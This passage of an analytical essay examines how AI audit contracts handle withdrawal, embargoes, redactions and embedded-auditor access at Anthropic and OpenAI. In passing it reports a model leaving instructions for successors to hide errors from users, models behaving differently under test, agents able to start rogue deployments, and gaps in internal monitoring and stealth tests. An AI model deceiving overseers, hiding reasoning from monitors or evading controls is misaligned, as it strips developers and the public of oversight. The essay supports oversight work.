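A right to leave silently can give a company much of the control over publication that an approval right would. The company can read METR's private report before deciding whether to stay in the project. If it dislikes the report, it can leave, and the public never learns what METR found or that the company took part. Suppose ten companies joined such a project and two left after reading alarming private reports. The public would then read about only eight companies, and the industry would look safer than it is, even if every published sentence were accurate.

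The threat that a company will leave can also affect the text, even if none does. METR says that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced the project's design, including the silent exit, and some smaller decisions. It contested redactions only when they seemed fairly important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Most of these choices are defensible individually, but readers can't learn from this report which company is the most careless.

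Withdrawal is cruder than approval, though, because a company can't use it to delete one sentence from the final report. In this project, the right to withdraw also ended once the company had approved its information. A company that leaves also gives up the credit for taking part. All four companies stayed, even though METR concluded that their agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them very robust. That is decent evidence that the companies would tolerate some bad news, but we can't infer from it how they would have reacted to worse.

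METR let companies withdraw from its pilot without being named. The pilot had no established template to follow, and some companies might have refused to join without this right. A later contract could keep most of the benefit by ending the right to withdraw before the auditor delivers its private findings. Alternatively, it could let a company leave at any time but allow the auditor to name it.

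### Embargoes and delays

Even an auditor with full control of its text may have to wait to publish, most often because of an embargo until the developer releases the model. OpenAI's contract excerpts create this embargo through their definition of confidential information, which covers the outputs of any model that is not public on the proposed publication date and any work the auditor produced by using that model. Results from a model are no longer confidential once it is released.

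The definition covers each version of a model separately, and auditors often test versions that customers never get. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final model and what it calls a "railfree" version. If OpenAI never releases such a version, results from it stay confidential after launch unless OpenAI approves publication. Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

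A short embargo is reasonable because it protects the company's launch plans, and because an early report might describe faults that the developer fixes before anyone outside the company encounters them. But it also prevents the public from using the audit to argue against a release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of its model finished only after broad deployment inside the company. That means many employees could already use the model while the results were still secret. If a company only uses a model internally, an embargo that lasts until release never ends. Ending the embargo on a fixed date, or on release if that comes sooner, would avoid this problem.

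Delaying publication can also give the developer time to fix a flaw. If an auditor finds a sentence that reliably makes a model explain how to culture a dangerous virus, publishing it at once would help criminals. Computer security researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details. An audit contract can set a similar delay, provided that it covers only the dangerous details and ends on a set date even if the developer hasn't finished the repair.

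Developers shouldn't be able to delay all bad news this way. In the earlier example of a monitor that recorded nothing for three weeks, an attacker gains very little from reading about the failure once the monitor works again, and the company's embarrassment doesn't justify waiting. In October 2026 METR proposed that developers commit to timely publication of assessments, according to Reuters. Readers can check whether an audit was timely if the audit report gives the dates on which the auditor finished testing, sent its draft and published.

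### Evidence from drug trials

AI auditing is too new to show how often companies use these powers, but medicine has a longer record. Drug companies pay doctors and universities to test new treatments. An ethics committee approves the plan for each trial, called the protocol, in advance, and the protocol often states who controls publication.

Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues examined clinical trial protocols in a 2006 letter to the medical journal *JAMA*. Their first sample was 44 industry-initiated trials that committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. According to Health Care Renewal's *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), half of the protocols gave the sponsor ownership of the data, the right to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 18 contained other constraints, such as a right to review the manuscript, and only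 four had no constraints. None of the published articles mentioned the constraints.

The researchers also read 44 protocols from 2004 and found no improvement. In 61% of them the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 32% had other constraints. A Danish version of the study, *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (2006), reports that in 16 of the older trials the sponsor could see the data as they accumulated, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. A sponsor that can watch the results come in and then stop the trial is much like an AI company that can read a private report and then withdraw.

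Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) found similar terms in other countries in a larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*. They examined 647 protocols with industry involvement from Switzerland, Germany and Canada that ethics committees had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 gave the company a right to disapprove or at least review manuscripts. They could compare 268 of the agreements with a published article, and 197 of those articles didn't report the agreement. In 25 articles the authors implied that they had been free to publish, but 18 of the matching protocols contained restrictions.

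These studies show that companies had the power to interfere and that readers rarely heard about it, but not how often companies used that power. Gøtzsche's older sample included only published trials, so it would have missed any that a sponsor had suppressed. Kasenda and colleagues combined approval rights with review rights because many protocols were worded too ambiguously to separate them. AI contracts that say only "review" can create the same ambiguity.

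The comparison with AI holds in one important respect, because in both fields a company with money at stake controls access to the evidence and the researcher needs its cooperation to have a career. METR has been more open than most of the trial authors, since it told readers about OpenAI's approval right without anyone having to obtain the contract. But the public sees only published audits, and other auditors may disclose less.

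Readers of AI audits are also worse off than readers of drug trials. Ethics committees kept the trial protocols, so researchers could later compare them with the published articles. No similar archive exists for AI audits, and one of OpenAI's contract excerpts lists the agreement's own terms as confidential information. A drug company also has to show its trial results to a regulator before it can sell the drug, even if it keeps them out of the journals, whereas the developer may be the only reader of a private AI audit.

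### The DeWitt clause

Database companies have banned customers from publishing test results. In 1982 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues compared several databases and published the scores. Oracle's database was very slow. According to DeWitt's account in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002), Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, phoned the head of DeWitt's department and demanded that the university fire him. The university refused. Most vendors, though not IBM, soon added a licence term forbidding customers to publish such scores, and the industry named it the *DeWitt clause*.

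Microsoft's DeWitt clause for its SQL Server database gave the company an approval right, under which everyone who accepted the licence needed its prior written approval to disclose any benchmark result to a third party. Moran (2003) quotes the clause in full in *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause*. Vendors have some reason to want this control, because a careless tester can make a good product look bad. Dicken, in *Transparency in benchmarking*, lists factors that affect a score, including data size, storage and configuration. But he concludes that fair benchmarks still help customers choose, and his company, PlanetScale, has dropped its own DeWitt clause.

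Databricks (2021) explains that the clause is a primary reason why published comparisons often hide product names. A reader may learn that one database is twice as fast as another, but not which database is faster. METR's readers face a similar gap because METR anonymized some information and avoided comparing AI companies. It agreed to do so in exchange for information it could not have got otherwise.

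Customers who benchmark a database have bought a product and measured its speed. They have received no confidential information, so the vendor has no secret to protect. An AI auditor with access to unreleased models and internal records does hold secrets, and a developer can fairly ask to check a draft for them. The DeWitt clause is much more like terms of service that restrict tests of a public chatbot than like an audit contract.

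Database vendors can also counter each other's restrictions on benchmarking in ways that auditors can't. Small Datum (2020) quotes terms from Amazon's cloud business under which anyone who benchmarks its services must let Amazon benchmark theirs and publish the results, whatever their own licence says. A nonprofit auditor has no product to offer in return. A customer who distrusts a database vendor can also buy a licence and run the test privately, but nobody outside the company can repeat an audit of a model the developer hasn't released.

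## Redactions, and the right to say what was removed

A developer that can't block a report can usually still ask the auditor to remove parts of it. The harm to readers depends on what the auditor removes and whether it may disclose the removal.

Developers also redact their own documents. Anthropic, for example, publishes risk reports with some passages removed, and has let METR read the full text and comment on the cuts. When a developer asks for cuts to the auditor's own report, usually no third party has read the full text and could object.

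### How a redaction clause works

The contract first sets the grounds for redaction. A closed list, agreed before anyone knows the findings, prevents the developer from adding new reasons afterwards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives four grounds for redacting its own risk reports: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. But this list is open-ended, since the reasons "include but are not limited to" these four. The intellectual property ground also covers "other confidential business information", which could describe almost any internal document. Anthropic says it aims to minimize redactions, but the policy's wording would allow a great many.

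The policy has different rules for outside reviewers' reports. Reviewers may not disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but Anthropic promises not to otherwise restrict what they publish, including criticism of its conduct.

After the auditor sends its draft, the developer asks for cuts. Suppose the auditor who found the three-week gap in monitoring writes: "The monitor recorded nothing from June 3 to June 24, because an update to the Falcon scheduler disconnected it. Monitoring of internal agents was unreliable." The developer replies that Falcon is the secret name of an unannounced system. A good clause sets a deadline for the developer to identify in writing the exact words it wants cut and the category of permitted redaction they fall under, so the auditor has a specific claim to dispute.

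The auditor can accept the cut, object to it or propose vaguer wording, such as "a software update". Vaguer wording probably settles most disputes, since it protects the secret and keeps the finding. If the two sides still disagree, the contract determines who makes the final decision. This is often the developer, unless the contract names an outside arbitrator.

When an auditor publishes a report with cuts, readers may not learn that anything was removed. If a cut is marked without explanation, they know only that something is missing. For example, one entry in the table of contents of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is "Appendix redacted". It comes just before an appendix on the security of the model's weights, so readers might guess its subject but can't be sure. A reason for each cut is more useful, and an explanation of how the cut affected the auditor's conclusions is more useful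 still.

### Removing a detail, the evidence or the conclusion

The reader loses almost nothing if the auditor removes the name "Falcon". But if the auditor removes the whole first sentence, only "Monitoring of internal agents was unreliable" remains. The reader then can't tell whether the failure lasted three minutes or three weeks, and has to trust the auditor's judgment that it mattered.

The developer might instead get the second sentence removed. An attentive reader could still draw the conclusion from the dates, but many people read only a report's summary, and a gap in the logs is easy to overlook when nobody explains it. Readers are also unlikely to notice that a conclusion is missing, because the remaining text looks complete.

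METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, omits part of the evidence for one of its conclusions. METR estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months by extending past trends under pessimistic assumptions. It projected that by April 2026 a model might complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 13 hours and 25 minutes, then used 20 hours as a conservative upper limit.

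METR listed the assumptions behind its assessment and summarised what OpenAI had told it about each. For instance, OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities. For the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit, METR wrote only that OpenAI had shared related confidential information.

A footnote adds that METR had allowed for the possibility that OpenAI already had a similar model 60 days before the release. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI told it anything, and the confidential information later let it make a more confident determination. Readers can follow the public calculation and see that the limit leaves a margin of more than six hours, but they can't judge whether the confidential information justifies that margin. METR had not independently verified OpenAI's statements.

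The cuts to METR's earlier report on GPT-5 seem less serious. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed them in a comment on the online forum LessWrong:

- further details and specific wording of the "assurance checklist", a set of questions about the model that METR had asked OpenAI to answer
- some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on August 1, 2025

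Sato wrote that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. That is reassuring about METR's independence, but readers also want to know whether the missing material could have led them to a different conclusion. The longer extracts might have, because a short extract can make a model's reasoning look clearer or more innocent than it was. A list like Sato's would be most useful at the top of the report, where every reader would find it.

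### The redactions in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argues that the model is very unlikely to act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic's technical employees and some outside reviewers could read the removed text.

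METR received the unredacted report on February 11, 2026. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it judged the redactions by four criteria:

1. **Scope:** the general nature and extent of the redactions.
2. **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave publicly.
3. **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
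4. **Materiality:** whether any redaction mattered to METR's own disagreements with the report.

Each of the five redactions had a footnote. Anthropic said four were made to protect intellectual property. METR broadly agreed, though it found that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic said the fifth was made for public safety, and METR would have added "operational security" as a reason.

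METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

This is good evidence about text the public can't read, because METR had no obvious reason to dispute labels if it meant to approve everything. Its corrections are useful because a reader who sees "public safety" may imagine instructions for a weapon, when the passage also concerns the security of the company's operations.

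Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication. METR rephrased one minor criticism to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed in scale and training from its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The criticism was presumably of Anthropic's argument that the two models were similar enough to expect similar behavior. METR replied that the changes were plausibly too significant for Opus 4.5's behavior to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6. Readers don't know how big the changes were, so they can't decide for themselves who is right.

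METR had the right to say that there were redactions, and it described this redaction. Anthropic also had a general veto over the review, which METR hopes to remove from later agreements. METR's appendix separately lists the criticisms it dropped because Anthropic had improved its report, so readers can distinguish these from any that METR had to make vaguer.

### What a redaction review can miss

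A developer can keep a fact from the public without redacting anything, by leaving it out of the report. Anthropic shared some information with METR only in private correspondence. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included that information in its report, but did publish some of it.

For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that people had done a basic check of those. Anthropic also disclosed problems with its experiments on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without a monitor noticing. Because of these problems, the published scores probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability to do this. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more worried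 that other experiments in the report had similar problems.

In other places readers learn only that METR changed its mind. METR objected that Anthropic needed to analyse why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. After Anthropic gave it some information about the cause, METR withdrew the objection and marked it as resolved by private correspondence, but did not publish the information.

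Omissions mattered more than redactions in a later review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The section had no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on nonpublic evidence, including a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the company's threshold. METR learned through correspondence that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question, and it called Anthropic's sentence inaccurate.

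A review limited to redactions would have missed this, because Anthropic had not removed anything. An auditor's contract should therefore let the auditor comment on what the developer left out as well as what it redacted.

### Two sets of terms at OpenAI

METR worked under quite different redaction terms on two projects at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. One was the investigation of the Hugging Face hack, which METR published as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report opens with a "redaction summary statement" that, except where the text notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

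That sentence allows for small unmarked cuts, but it tells readers that every important cut is marked in the text and that METR decided which cuts were important.

The other project was the July and August pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which METR and Redwood Research gave the company 61 pages and the public a broad summary. According to CNA, OpenAI could also redact sensitive information, and the two auditors could not independently disclose those redactions, although they had been able to in some earlier evaluations. The auditors expected greater transparency in future. They said the pilot was never meant to give the public a full view of the monitoring system, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*.

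A detailed account of how a monitor works could help someone evade it, which is a good reason to keep much of such a report private. But that doesn't explain why the auditors couldn't say whether OpenAI had redacted anything. A sentence such as "OpenAI removed two technical details, neither important to our conclusions" wouldn't help an attacker.

The restriction could also hurt OpenAI. Even if the company removed nothing from the summary, the auditors had no independent right to say so, and a suspicious reader may assume that it removed damaging findings. The terms were tolerable for a trial meant to show what deep access for outside researchers could look like, but they would be a poor model for an audit meant to reassure the public.

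### Why white-box findings are especially hard to check

Auditors increasingly need to look inside models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) explains that models can now often tell a test from real use and behave differently when tested, which makes black-box tests for deception less reliable. But white-box findings depend on technical details of the model that developers guard closely.

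Consider an invented example. A language model processes text through a long series of steps called *layers*. Within a layer, researchers can sometimes identify a *feature*, a pattern in the model's intermediate values that corresponds to some idea or behavior. They can weaken the pattern and see what changes. Suppose an auditor writes:

> In layer 41 of 80, we weakened a feature that becomes active before the model misleads a user. Deceptive answers fell from 30% to 5%. The feature first appeared when the developer began rewarding the model for high customer ratings.

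The developer asks the auditor to remove the layer, the architecture and the training details. The published version reads, "Weakening an internal feature reduced deceptive answers from 30% to 5%." The table shows what the reader loses with each cut and what the auditor might be able to print instead.

| Removed from the report | What the reader can no longer judge | A possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
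| The layer | Whether the feature acts early in the model's processing or only near the end, when it is choosing its words | "About halfway through the model" |
| The architecture | How large a part of the model the auditor changed | The model's scores on ordinary tests before and after the change |
| The training details | Why the model deceives, and whether its successor is likely to do the same | "A stage of training that the developer still uses" |

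The two remaining percentages mean little unless the auditor gives the number of questions. If there were 1,000 in each condition, deceptive answers fell from 300 to 50. The margins of error are then about three percentage points and one point, so chance can't explain the drop. If there were only 20 in each condition, deceptive answers fell from six to one. Chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in 11 even if weakening the feature had no effect.

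The reader also needs to know what the model did instead of deceiving. In the larger test, 250 deceptive answers disappeared. If 240 of them became refusals, the auditor has found a way to make the model refuse to answer, which is much less interesting than a way to make it honest. It would also help to run a control in which the auditor weakens an unrelated feature by the same amount. If deception again fell to about 5%, the effect would not be specific to the original feature.

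The auditor can publish all these results without revealing a trade secret. It should plan such measurements before the work starts, because it may no longer have access to the developer's systems when it learns what it has to remove.

Substitutes can't make up for every redaction. The layer number would help a second auditor with access to the same weights, but an ordinary reader couldn't use it to repeat the test. The training details are a greater loss, because the most important part of this finding is that a common business practice may have taught the model to deceive, and other developers might be making the same mistake. If the developer removes those details as a trade secret, it also removes that conclusion.

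Readers can often check a black-box finding by typing a similar question into the public product, but they have no similar way to check a finding about a feature inside a closed model. White-box access therefore gives the auditor stronger evidence but makes readers more dependent on the auditor's word.

### Remedies

The least burdensome remedy for the developer is to give auditors the right to disclose the limits placed on their reports. The developer's secrets stay protected, and it is less likely to make unnecessary cuts because the auditor will report them. OpenAI accepted a version of this in November 2026, when it agreed that Apollo Research could explain how redactions affected Apollo's conclusions, according to terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

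An auditor can describe material that it can't publish. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of assumptions about Claude Opus 4, but METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how one answer changed. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, where a monitor would look for them. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

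The right to say what was removed helps readers only if the auditor uses it to be specific. "We made minor redactions for confidentiality" is nearly useless, whereas readers of "We removed the size of the training change, on which our second criticism depends" know exactly which argument to treat with caution. Occasionally even a description of a cut would reveal the secret, so the contract might let the auditor name only the category of information removed in those cases.

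Another remedy is to give an unredacted copy to someone who can act on it. Under its policy, Anthropic sends its full risk reports to its board, to its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that appoints some of the directors) and to staff with regular clearance. Staff are useful recipients because there are many of them and Anthropic expects them to raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much.

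The policy makes these promises about Anthropic's own reports, but it does not promise that the board will see an outside reviewer's draft before redaction. An audit contract could let the auditor send the full text directly to a committee of directors who don't work for the company, so that managers couldn't soften it first. The directors would still have a duty to the company, and the public wouldn't know whether they had acted on the report. At a minimum, the committee could confirm publicly that it had received the full report and say whether it accepted the conclusions.

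A government body has less reason to protect the company's reputation and may have the power to order changes. It is the better recipient when the redacted passage describes an urgent danger that publication would make worse. But it needs secure storage, staff who can understand the findings, and legal authority to keep the report out of public records. Officials can also ignore a report, and its secrecy would then shield both them and the developer from public scrutiny.

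A second auditor could compare the full and public versions of the first auditor's report and apply METR's four criteria. This would take much less time than a new audit. METR's 2025 review suggests that such a check can also improve the public text. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise redacted evidence about how far Opus 4's abilities might exceed those of an earlier model, because METR thought the evidence was important to its assessment. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods as well as more computing power, but it did not publish the estimate.

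The main drawback of a second opinion is that another organisation would hold the secrets. The contract also has to say when one is necessary. Anthropic's policy guarantees an outside review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the executive in charge of the policy, the board or the trust decides whether a report meets that description. The wording seems to let any one of them trigger the review, so the trust could probably insist on it over management's objections. An auditor could not insist on a review, even if the developer had redacted important evidence from the auditor's own report.

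For white-box findings, the second auditor should also have access to the model. In the invented example, the auditor could read the secret layer number, weaken the same feature and publish only whether deceptive answers again fell from 30% to about 5%. Readers still wouldn't know where the feature was, but they would know whether the second auditor had reproduced the result.

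## The embedded assessment agreements of late 2026, compared

Developers and auditors negotiate secrecy, publication and redaction together, so an auditor may accept a weak term on one to get a strong term on another. Anthropic and OpenAI announced several such agreements in October and November 2026, all for auditors who work inside the company. The terms differ considerably between auditors.

### The Hugging Face investigation

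Earlier embedded work was brief. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise, published in March 2026, in which a METR employee looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring. The summer review of OpenAI's monitoring also took three weeks, from July 21 to August 11. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher.

The three investigators of the July 2026 Hugging Face hack, two from METR and one from Redwood, had six days on site and far more material than they could read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they acknowledged that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote in August that these agents often left out key details, sounded too confident or were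 wrong.

The terms on time and staffing therefore affected the quality of the evidence by limiting how much of it a person could read. More days would not have solved everything because, according to Greenblatt, researchers also lack good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

### The September pledges

Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12, committed Anthropic to embedding outside auditors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the same day with his own pledge, promising auditors "employee-like access". Six days later Anthropic described embedded auditors as having access comparable to an employee's.

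Anthropic's agreement with METR mostly lists exceptions to the auditor's access, whereas OpenAI's agreements mostly list what the auditor may see. A contract that lists only exceptions gives the auditor the freedom an employee usually has to search the company's files, open a document that nobody mentioned and ask a colleague what it means. If the contract lists permissions instead, everything else is off limits, including whatever neither side thought of.

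OpenAI set out its own plans on September 22 in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the document relies on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, made up of specific claims that evidence can test. OpenAI wanted outsiders to check whether the evidence supported its safety cases and whether its staff had followed the conditions in them. It also wanted time to fix problems before auditors published them, and the right to request redactions.

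In the week of October 12, Reuters reported on the two companies' demands for control over publication. On October 14, METR proposed instead that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in negotiations.

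### Anthropic's three tiers

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, where auditors carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said that after the review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

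In the middle tier, auditors receive more information, don't need approval, and can publicly challenge any redactions that Anthropic requires. Neither Reuters nor Infobae names an auditor in this tier. METR, the only member of the top tier, has similar publication rights and also gets employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

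Anthropic says an auditor of frontier models needs expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. SecureBio lacks the freedom to publish, so it falls short of Anthropic's own standard. That may be acceptable for an auditor working on a trial basis, but readers shouldn't treat its reports as the same kind of document as METR's just because Anthropic calls both organisations independent evaluators.

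METR's six staff have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. The architecture exception could weaken some conclusions. An auditor who can't see how a model is built has less evidence for judging whether an earlier model's behavior is a good guide to the next one's, a judgment METR made with Opus 4.6.

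The exception for privileged information is normal, but it could come to cover more records. Companies often ask lawyers to investigate serious incidents, partly to keep the records privileged. If a developer did this routinely, the auditor would lose some of the most candid accounts of what went wrong. Nobody has reported that Anthropic does this. A contract could limit the loss by giving the auditor the underlying facts, such as logs and dates, even when a lawyer's analysis of them stays private.

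METR can publicly describe the redactions that Anthropic requires and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic has no veto and can redact only on predefined grounds that it describes as narrow, so it has much less control than it had over METR's Opus 4.6 review. Readers would need the list of grounds to judge whether they are narrow.

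Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because bank examiners work for the government and the bank can't remove them, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raised a different objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that six people with an employee's access receive as many documents as an employee does, and will spend most of their time keeping up. Large banks, by contrast, have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. The Hugging Face investigators' trouble with their transcripts suggests he has a point. METR's team has more time, but it has a whole company to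 examine.

### OpenAI's four auditors

OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16. Auditors can receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. What each auditor receives depends on the scope it has agreed with OpenAI.

**Apollo Research**, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will look for *subversion*, meaning a model's attempts to weaken the training or controls that keep it or its successors in line with its developer's intentions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had already found similar behavior in GPT-5.6 Sol, which during training began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors from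 users.

Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the remaining three. For its work on training, it gets the relevant code and data, records of training runs that include the rewards and any available reasoning, and access to query checkpoints. OpenAI limits this access to the agreed claims and to particular models and periods. It can also withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property.

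These claims are much more specific than "OpenAI's models are safe", and evidence could count against each of them. They partly address Ajeya Cotra's worry that developers don't make claims an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. But the scope is narrow, so if Apollo notices a serious problem unrelated to subversion, it may have no right to pursue it.

**METR** will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, looking for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. METR can query checkpoints from the run and read records of what the model did and what the monitors flagged. It sets its own priorities within the run and can design new experiments as it learns more.

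OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misaligned behavior METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on another review of OpenAI's monitoring, broader than the summer one, but haven't settled its scope. METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are useful to compare because the auditor is the same. METR can report on risks, incidents and company practices at Anthropic, while its agreement with OpenAI so far covers one training run. The difference presumably reflects what each developer was willing to offer.

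**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's models and judge the quality of its tests. OpenAI runs these tests after a model's main training to check for deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward by cheating. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models and their unedited written reasoning. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents, and can run some of their own tools. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access.

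Transluce can ask for more access during the audit, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This may be the most useful term in any of the four agreements. A reader usually can't tell whether an auditor ignored a subject or never got the chance to look at it, and a list of requests shows which. The term also gives OpenAI a reason to approve requests, because any refusal will appear in the report.

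**Goodfire** specialises in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help find the causes of unwanted behavior. Their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings as the work goes on. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire's publications will be closer to those of a research partner than those of an auditor.

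### Disputes and delays

OpenAI published protocols alongside the agreements. They cover scope, on-site security, employee discussions, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Transluce gives the most detail on disputes. It first takes a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the matter to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, it can raise the matter with the committee directly.

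The committee is more independent than the managers whose decision Transluce would be disputing, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance. The process includes no outside arbitrator. At Anthropic, METR's published remedy is to criticise a redaction publicly. An appeal can get an auditor a missing document during the audit, which later criticism can't do, but public criticism at least tells readers that there was a disagreement.

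OpenAI's auditors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay. This follows the September document's principle that a developer should have time to fix what an auditor finds. A clause that allows such a delay should also let the auditor test the fixes before the delay ends. When METR and Redwood published the monitoring review, OpenAI had told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Without that testing, readers wait longer and still have only the developer's word that the problem is gone.

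### How attestation works

Apollo can't publish information based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Return to the invented case of the monitor that recorded nothing for three weeks in June, and suppose that an engineer on the approved list mentions it to Apollo. The process would probably go like this:

1. Apollo writes down the claim it wants to publish, for instance that the monitor recorded nothing from June 3 to June 24.
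2. It looks for the gap in the records it already has. If the logs show it, Apollo can report the gap as its own finding, subject to redaction, and doesn't need an attestation.
3. If the logs don't settle the matter, Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to the claim.
4. OpenAI investigates, then confirms the claim, proposes a correction or declines.
5. Apollo publishes the confirmed statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

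Such a rule makes sense because the engineer may have misremembered the dates, or may not know that a second monitor was running throughout. OpenAI could also dismiss an engineer's remark as a misunderstanding, but it would find it much harder to disown a formal attestation. The attestation is still only the company's word, though, so it deserves less weight than something Apollo saw in the logs.

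The rule may also discourage employees from talking. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm the gap, the request reveals that somebody mentioned it, and perhaps only three engineers knew. After the October dismissals, those three might prefer to say nothing. Apollo could reduce this risk by searching the logs first and asking for an attestation only as a last resort. But its access covers only agreed periods. If the period began in July, Apollo couldn't search the June logs and would have to ask OpenAI.

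OpenAI might decline to confirm something true, because a formal admission can become evidence in court. California sued the company in November. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face hack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawyer might reasonably advise OpenAI to attest to as little as possible.

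The usefulness of reporting a refusal then depends largely on how specific Apollo can be. It presumably can't repeat the unconfirmed claim, since that would defeat the purpose of the rule. Readers would learn almost nothing from "OpenAI declined to attest to one statement", but "OpenAI declined to attest to a statement about whether its monitoring was continuous in June" would warn them.

### Evidence, unfavorable findings and internal models

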